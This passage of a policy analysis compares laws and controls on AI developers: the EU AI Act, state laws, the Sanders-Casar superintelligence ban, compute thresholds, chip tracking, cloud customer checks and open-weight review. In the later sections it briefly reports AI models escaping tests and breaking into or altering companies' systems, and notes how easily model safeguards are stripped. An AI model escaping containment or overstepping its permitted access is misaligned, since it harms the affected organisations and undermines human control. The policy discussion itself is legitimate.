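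The European Union's AI Act covers many more developers. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That much computing costs only $100,000 to $210,000 at the rental prices used earlier. Covenant-72B, the pooled model, would qualify, and its provider would have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the Act waives most of the documentation for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

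These European duties apply when a developer places a model on the market, whether by selling it, giving it away in the course of business, or building it into its own product. A model that a company uses only for internal work generally doesn't count, as long as the work isn't essential to a service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. California's law goes further. It applies from the start of training, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. That matters if the world's most dangerous model is at some point one that its developer has never released.

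In the United States, by contrast, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 rules out mandatory federal licensing and directs prosecutors to pursue AI-enabled computer crime. This is close to what Howard wanted, since it leaves developers alone and punishes harmful use. The order binds federal agencies but not Congress, and it didn't stop Illinois from enacting SB 315 a month later. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he still opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

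Dean Ball, who helped to write the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, alleges that an informal licensing regime exists all the same. This is hard to test, because a company that holds back a model until officials are comfortable with it may just be acting prudently. If Ball is right, companies bear much of the burden of a licence but have no published standard to meet and no right of appeal. Such a regime would also cover only developers who talk to officials.

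### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, on September 23, 2026. Sanders' office wrote in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill's purpose is "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", but its text covers far more people.

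The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that "match" people across a broad range of tasks and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Dropping "match" matters a good deal because a general-purpose model can plausibly already match an average person at a broad range of desk work.

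A second ban, which may matter more in practice, covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these characteristics. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Roll Call also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics.

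Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The objection looks right, judging by the wording the magazine quotes. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". The deception criterion is even easier to meet, because quite small models can lie convincingly in a chat. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably reads it more narrowly, but prosecutors wouldn't be bound by his reading.

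The pause, a separate measure, would immediately stop work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeds that threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department, in effect a licence, to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

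*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that laboratories would have to give the department complete access to their computers and buildings, and that its head could change the definition of advanced AI as the technology developed. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

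A person who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, ten times the British maximum for making a hacking tool. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution, and employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. Recklessness is enough for the criminal penalties, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone broke the rules on purpose. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk.

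Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from employees of two companies the bill would restrain: a safety researcher at OpenAI and, in a personal capacity, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Common Dreams presents the bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But some supporters of regulation think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban adopted by only one country. The bill would instruct the government to seek international agreements, though the domestic pause would take effect without them.

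When the sponsors introduced the bill, Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers in November, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes their plans for many new AI laws from January 2027. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) shows that the party was still arguing for such laws in December. Wilkins thinks the Sanders and Casar bill is gaining support, but isn't sure that moderate Democrats will back it.

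The bill as written is very unlikely to become law while Trump is president. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

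A narrower bill has better prospects than the full ban. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might vote for it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who declined to endorse the ban, has called instead for an AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Incident Reporting Act.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would require testing rather than a charter. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme of standardised and classified tests, including deliberate attempts to break each system's safeguards. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, and would develop options that could include nationalisation.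 Any permanent oversight or nationalisation would follow the tests.

### Four developers

The table applies these rules to four invented developers. A student fine-tunes a downloaded model for a few hundred dollars. A funded group trains its own model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $5 million to $10 million in rented computing. A group of criminals modifies downloaded weights to help break into networks. A large firm trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns well over $500 million a year.

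| | State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | EU AI Act | Existing computer-crime law | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student** | Not covered | Not covered | Only with criminal intent | Covered if the model has a listed trait |
| **Funded group** | Not covered | Basic duties, if it places the model on the EU market | Only with criminal intent | Below the pause line, but covered if the model has a listed trait |
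| **Criminals** | Not covered | In practice, not covered | Covered, at least in Britain and often in the US | Covered if the model has a listed trait |
| **Large firm** | Covered | Full duties, if it places the model on the EU market | Only with criminal intent | Paused, then needs a charter; banned if the model has a listed trait |

California's law doesn't apply to the student, even if the downloaded model itself took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The state counts the original training run, but the law covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing, and the student has done neither.

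The European guidelines have a similar rule for people who modify models. A modifier normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third costs roughly $3.5 million to $7 million. The rule sensibly spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork. But removing a model's refusals can cost almost nothing, so the rule is also least likely to impose legal duties on people who make a model dangerous in the cheapest way.

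The funded group is the most worrying gap in coverage because its members may not be amateurs. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations. A group working at that scale could have produced one of the strongest downloadable models in the world without falling under any of the three state laws. In Europe it would have only the basic duties, unless the Commission designated its model a systemic risk, which it can do below the usual compute threshold if the model's capabilities justify it.

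Criminals could in theory come under the AI Act too. Selling a modified model to subscribers on a hacking forum is a commercial activity, so a gang that did enough further training would be a provider and would need a copyright policy. No one expects gangs to comply. In practice they are subject to criminal law, which depends on intent, and intent can be difficult to prove.

The rules for large firms therefore miss rogue and amateur developers, mostly by design. California and New York wrote their laws to supervise companies that might cause a catastrophe with a new frontier model, so they had no reason to mention students. The laws may still help indirectly, since a company that tests its model before publishing the weights might find a danger in time to keep them private, though no state law requires it to do so. Neither state gets a report when the publisher is a Chinese company that trains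 below the threshold.

The Sanders and Casar bill is the only one of these measures that covers all four, because its ban on listed traits applies to systems of any size and extends to possession. Anyone in the United States who downloaded GLM-5.3, which can turn a published Firefox repair into a working attack, would possess a banned system. A shopkeeper running a much weaker agent that had learned to bluff might possess one too. A law that so many people could be breaking can't be enforced evenly. Prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge, and they would probably choose people they already suspected of something else. That could be useful against a ransomware gang, but it gives the government a great deal of discretion over everybody else.

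### Why compute makes a poor dividing line

The three thresholds used so far (10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations) have a great advantage over tests of what a model can do, because a developer can estimate its training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, compared four bases for a regulatory threshold: the size of the developer, the cost of the model, the model's measured abilities and risks, and its impact on the world. It found training compute the most attractive measure of cost, but best combined with other measures for most purposes. It was more sceptical of general thresholds based on company size, because a small company can build a risky model. LawAI, commenting on a draft, agreed that foundation models deserve their own rules and attributed the problem to the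 models' characteristics rather than to their creators, who vary considerably. SB 53 nevertheless makes its heaviest duties depend on revenue. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no customers could train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law would require it to do little more than publish a web page and report incidents.

Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is a problem for these laws. Anthropic may well have trained other models above that threshold, which would keep the company within California's law. But the duty to publish a report on release applies to each new frontier model, so it doesn't cover a Claude model below the threshold, even if that model is among the most capable in the world. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company could train just under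 the threshold and publish nothing.

Kimi K3 shows how far a strong model can be from the line. Since it uses about 104 billion weights for each token, at six operations per weight, its pretraining would reach 10²⁶ only with

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 160 trillion, more than four times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Moonshot probably used far fewer. Reinforcement learning would add something, but K3 most likely falls below the American line. The European line corresponds to 16 trillion tokens, which K3 may well have passed.

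Lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic has recommended for large developers, would fix part of this but increase the number of models to supervise. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest known run, that threshold would now be 9.4 × 10²⁵, almost the same as California's fixed one. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it rises as the largest training runs grow, while the computing needed for any particular dangerous capability falls, so it is useful for monitoring the frontier but not hobbyists.

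Distillation weakens the count further, because the operations that trained the stronger model don't count towards the new one's total.

Lawmakers expected the thresholds to go out of date. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting in 2027, and the European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act. Combining a lower compute threshold with capability tests would be better still. Either change would cover more models like K2.5, but not the student or the gang, because their own computing is too small for any threshold that exempts ordinary users.

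### Constitutional objections

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish, which lawyers call prior restraints. In the closest precedent, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him that he needed a licence as an arms exporter. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code is a form of expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final judgment followed. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

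Model weights are a harder case than source code. The panel in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. Supporters of protection for weights can answer that the Supreme Court has treated creating and spreading information as speech, and that researchers learn a great deal by studying weights. Both points have some force, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

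Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate what they do. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. A government could use the same argument to defend a ban on publishing a model that helps people make pathogens. The argument would be much weaker for stopping a project like Marin from publishing its training recipe, because the recipe is plainly text written for people to read.

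The stage at which a licence applies therefore matters legally as well as practically. Running thousands of chips for three months is conduct, so a licence to train a model looks more like a permit for a chemical plant than like censorship. A licence to publish weights is closer to what Bernstein challenged. The licence to train is easier to defend legally, but it does not cover someone who only downloads a model.

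Reporting duties raise a smaller First Amendment problem. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI company could argue that a compulsory safety plan is forced speech too. California can reply that a plan for preventing mass casualties is a factual account of the company's own precautions, not an opinion on a political controversy.

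Vagueness is a serious problem for the Sanders and Casar bill. A criminal law has to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave the police to make up the standard. Reason notes that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, and that people could argue about whether AI is "greatly" accelerating research if it doubles the pace, as METR estimated it had at Anthropic. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is even vaguer, because nobody knows what leads to it. Supporters can answer that courts tolerate some vagueness where a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind, and that the new department could publish precise tests. The second answer is better, but it works only if nobody faces prosecution before the tests exist.

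Due process also requires that people have a fair chance to know their duties. In 1957 the Supreme Court threw out a Los Angeles woman's conviction for failing to register as a felon, because nothing had alerted her to the requirement. An amateur who downloaded a model in 2026 and forgot about it could make a similar argument if possession were banned. The usual reply is that people who handle obviously dangerous things, such as corrosive acid, should expect regulation. It seems fair to expect this of somebody who trains a hacking model, but much less fair to expect it of somebody with an old chatbot on a laptop.

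Companies face the same difficulty if a department can move the threshold, because a training run could be legal when it begins and illegal before it ends. Congress could largely solve this by requiring advance notice of any change and exempting runs already under way. Forced dissolution and ten-year bans would need a proper hearing in any case.

### Who gains from a licence

The main policy objection is that licences can entrench the companies that hold them, and those companies may capture the regulator. Anderljung and colleagues conceded this about their own scheme. The sponsors want to stop a few chief executives from writing their own rules, but the department created to prevent this could end up letting them do it. Some of those executives have called for more government oversight, which critics of regulation can easily read as an attempt to keep competitors out.

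One answer is to exempt small developers, as the states do. SB 53's threshold is $500 million in revenue, so the law is unlikely to make any start-up fail. But any rule that exempts small competitors also exempts amateurs, and a regulator can't easily tell in advance which small developers are harmless.

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would have almost the reverse effect on competition. It would stop the few companies that train above 10²⁵ operations, while smaller companies could keep training below that threshold and catch up, as could any company abroad. An incumbent seeking protection from competitors would do better under a charter system that took effect immediately. Casar replies on grounds of fairness, arguing that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

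Whether licensing concentrates power also depends on how many companies could build frontier models if no licence were required. If only five can afford the research, licensing removes little competition, and a supervisor might even restrain them. If fifty could, licensing would remove much more competition and give many more developers a reason to work without a licence.

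## Controls on chips, cloud computing and published weights

Even developers who ignore the law need to buy or rent chips, and those who don't train their own model need weights that somebody else has published. Governments can try to control access to these without knowing who the developers are or what they intend. Controls on chips and cloud computing mostly affect rogue and amateur developers who train a model from scratch or pool their hardware. Controls on weights affect those who modify an open-weight model or build an agent around one, which are the cheaper and more popular routes.

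### Registering chips and clusters

A chip registry records who owns each advanced AI chip. Owners have to report when they acquire, sell or scrap one, much as they would with a car. The American think tank CNAS (2025) proposed a version for exports, in which companies would notify the government whenever they ship a controlled chip abroad or transfer its ownership. An H100 costs about $25,000, so the paperwork would add little to its price.

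A registry works only if it covers most chips, and a new one would start with many missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. Even the low figure is ten times the number of chips needed to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Most of these chips presumably belong to companies rather than gangs, but the owners are unlikely to register them voluntarily.

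Registering clusters instead of single chips would spare people who own only a few. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the strictest detailed plan of this kind. It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would restrict new training according to how much computing it used. The table shows how its rules would apply to retraining some familiar models.

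| Training compute | Rule | Cost in rented H100s | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction | Up to $10,000 to $21,000 | nanochat, the $100 chatbot |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Up to $1 million to $2.1 million | INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than that | Open Athena's 535-billion-weight model, Kimi K2.5, GPT-4 |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the computing power used for training at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because in a few years better methods will produce more capable models with the same computing power.

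Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to register it and keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so they would take 18 days to do 10²² operations and almost five years to do 10²⁴. A group with one small cluster could therefore hide a run that needs approval, but would be unlikely to wait the years needed to finish a banned one.

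Better algorithms would undermine both limits. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban much research on training methods and to allow only approved methods in monitored runs. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers.

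Whether the treaty is worthwhile depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it, and that an American pause alone might gain only six months before a Chinese company caught up. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would worry more that the treaty stops most academic work on large models and gives governments surveillance powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues concede that the powers could be abused and that the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist.

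The plan is strong against rogue developers who need to train a large model. Its only significant restriction on people who modify or build on existing models would be a ban on fine-tuning with more than 10²³ operations.

### Checking where a chip is

A registry contains only what owners report, so a regulator needs some way to check it. In a location check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. The server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds the chip can be no further away than

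½ × 10 milliseconds × 300 kilometres per millisecond = 1,500 kilometres.

Internet connections are slower than light, so the servers have to be fairly close to the approved sites, or honest owners will seem to have moved their chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says satellite navigation wouldn't work because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

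Verifying the location of chips looks affordable, though perhaps less so than its first supporters thought. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the policy institute IAPS, estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It predicts that the checks will give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns of serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads and an independent organisation to run the servers.

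A location check could expose a smuggler whose chips turn up in the wrong country. A ransomware gang that keeps its chips in an approved country would pass, because the check doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats these as separate problems.

By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of verification. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8. The bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. On December 9 the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee, with final votes in both chambers still to follow, according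 to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, examined the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose the mechanism, such as location checks or periodic audits. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. The objection is sensible, but the department could meet it by making the audits unannounced. The March version doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, so it wouldn't affect an American gang that runs its cluster there.

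The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, his account fits the technical research better than the association's does.

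### Chips that need a licence to run

A stronger control would build enforcement into the chip itself. The chip would hold a digital licence for a set period and stop working unless an authority renewed it. A stolen chip would therefore become useless when its licence ran out. A related design would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips.

If most chips worked this way, an authority could block anyone who trained a model from scratch or pooled data-centre chips without permission. It could also refuse a licence to anyone who used such chips to modify or run a downloaded model. However, the authority couldn't tell from a licence what a chip was doing, so the chip would also need a meter that counts its operations.

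*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews how close such devices are to working. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner can get at them through the chip's software. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips would have the device.

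That is five and a half to eight years in all. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a single chip will be able to do the equivalent of today's 10²⁵ FLOP run about six years from now. The licences might therefore become common only once a single old, unlicensed chip is enough for such a run.

They would also create a new danger, because anyone who controlled the renewals or stole the authority's signing key could shut down the computers of a hospital or a political opponent. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering, doesn't include such a system. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

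### Identifying cloud customers

An outsider who can't buy chips can rent them from a cloud company, but the company can refuse. It already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Under a "know your customer" rule like the ones banks follow, it would also ask who owns the customer's business and what the computing is for. It could warn the regulator when a customer's total use approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Ansari thinks that companies could use billing records for this now, and that the identity checks need only ordinary engineering work.

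Software can also guess what customers are doing from their chips' power use and network traffic. In tests on ten kinds of model, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. If one customer in 1,000 was running a forbidden job, and the software misclassified 5% of both guilty and innocent customers, it would flag about 50 innocent customers for each guilty one. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask a customer about their work, but not enough to justify cutting them off.

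The United States briefly had rules of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

His administration's newer rule is about China. Since 2009 the government had held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, so Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres even if they weren't allowed to buy them (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced an interim rule to narrow this loophole (BIS, 2026). Under its main test, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that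 the chips will go to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*).

An H100 counts as about 15,800 of these units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. In a year, that many chips can do nearly 10²⁵ operations, almost twice what Moonshot is estimated to have used for Kimi K2.5. The rule may well slow the largest Chinese companies, but it leaves enough computing power to train a strong open-weight model. It doesn't apply to a gang based in Britain, for example.

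A bipartisan pair of representatives introduced a Cloud Security Act in June. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. American policy has also been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that in January, while Congress discussed limits on remote access, the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. None of these measures requires an American cloud company to identify its ordinary customers or report a large training run.

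Even a strict rule would mainly stop people who rent chips to train from scratch. Renting eight H100s for a day can be plenty for fine-tuning, and a cloud company would see only an ordinary small customer. In that day the chips do about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, far below the level at which even Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

### When the chips are in many places

Most of these controls assume that a large training run happens in one place or at one company. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two exceptions. In distributed training, a single organisation combines several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips without central coordination. No fully decentralised network existed in 2025, and the 2026 projects that pool chips still have people in charge.

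Kryś and colleagues expect four problems for governments. The first is "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one large job among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Criminals do the same with banks when they split a large deposit into small ones. Cloud companies could detect compute structuring only by sharing information about their customers, and Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks is moving too slowly. Large training runs would also become harder to find, because they would no longer need one enormous building with its own power supply.

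The spread of capabilities is another worry, especially if companies stop publishing weights and pooled training becomes the main way for outsiders to get a strong model. What Long calls the No-Off Problem is also expected, both in training models and in running them. Today anyone who runs a large open-weight model for many users needs a cluster, which a government can close, but strangers might one day run such a model together without one.

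Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that governments should ban pooled training. This kind of training could limit the power of the biggest companies and let people train on private records without handing them over. They stress that spreading chips out doesn't reduce the number required, so export controls still matter. They think governments may not need to intervene at all if pooled models stay well behind the frontier and society can develop good enough defences.

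Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a determined developer could exceed the thresholds of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP without owning any cluster large enough to require registration, using hardware that costs $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion respectively. A successful gang could perhaps find $1.6 million, but the resulting model would be far weaker than ones it could download for free. The people who can spend $3.8 billion in secret mostly work for governments. This gap in registration therefore matters more for a treaty between states, or for a large company that wants to avoid regulation, than for today's amateur and criminal developers. It would matter more to them if free models stopped being released.

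Rahman, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rated possible remedies by judgement rather than measurement. The table gives the ratings for the four that Rahman recommends.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
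| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Chip tracking works because a training run scattered across many sites wastes some of its computing, so it needs more chips than the same run in a single data centre. If many registered chips stopped reporting their location at once, that would be a warning. But older chips may never be able to report, and they remain useful for years.

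Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. Every hidden site needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them could report it. America's financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports, and Rahman wants the same for unauthorised training. Rewarding informants is probably the best value of the four measures, though it would do little against one person working alone or a state that jails informants.

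The memory limit would close a gap in Scher and colleagues' plan, which counts a cluster's speed but not its memory, which determines how large a model it can hold. Rahman would require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and estimates that this would raise the cost of a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations by about half. The limit would also affect people who only run models. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1,560 gigabytes, so anyone who kept them all in fast memory would have to register, even though twelve H200s can hold them and stay below Scher and colleagues' limit on speed. This is one of the few hardware rules that would reveal who was running the largest open models, though not what they were doing with them.

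Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia inspected each other's sites for years. Evidence found at one hidden site could lead inspectors to the others. However, inspectors would usually depend on the registry or an informant for a reason to choose a particular address.

### Reviewing and restricting weights

Chip controls do little about a developer who starts from a published model, so the remaining option is to control what companies publish. The United States and China both moved in that direction in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation. The Treasury secretary threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies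 may supply to a foreign firm. China's government was reportedly considering export limits on its own companies' AI, including open weights.

The American complaint was mainly about intellectual property, and penalties for distillation would reduce the danger only if distillation explained the model's strength. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, and Nathan Lambert both doubted that it did. China's reported motive is more relevant to rogue developers. Uren thinks its government won't tolerate for long the release of powerful hacking tools that anyone can use. Chinese export limits would also reduce outsiders' choice of new models more than American ones would, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest. Moonshot published K3's weights that month, and the American government decided against a ban.

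Uren opposes a ban because open models also help defenders, and cites the case of Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company instead ran an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company. Special access to closed models for verified defenders might also have solved the problem, but Hugging Face didn't have it at the time.

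Testing models before their weights are published is a milder policy than a ban. The Trump administration has a voluntary review programme, but little about it is public and it apparently excludes open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticises this exclusion, using the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. It would be odd to review the closed version and exempt the open one, since published weights cannot be recalled.

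Reviewers should test an open model with its safeguards already removed, in line with the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. This answers the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy's weaker reply is that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into a new model. A researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct, which a proper review would have to establish.

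MacCarthy also wants governments to ban models that fail the review. Critics say this is impossible because people around the world copy new weights within minutes. MacCarthy answers that bad actors would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and that an American ban could reach both. This is probably true of someone like the man with a grudge against his employer, who might give up if the weights were hard to find. But a gang needs only one copy, from anywhere, and can run it on its own chips. The review is therefore much more useful before publication, when a refusal can still keep the weights private. In the United States, a compulsory licence to publish would also face the constitutional objections to prior restraints.

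Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that outsiders have less to unlock. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

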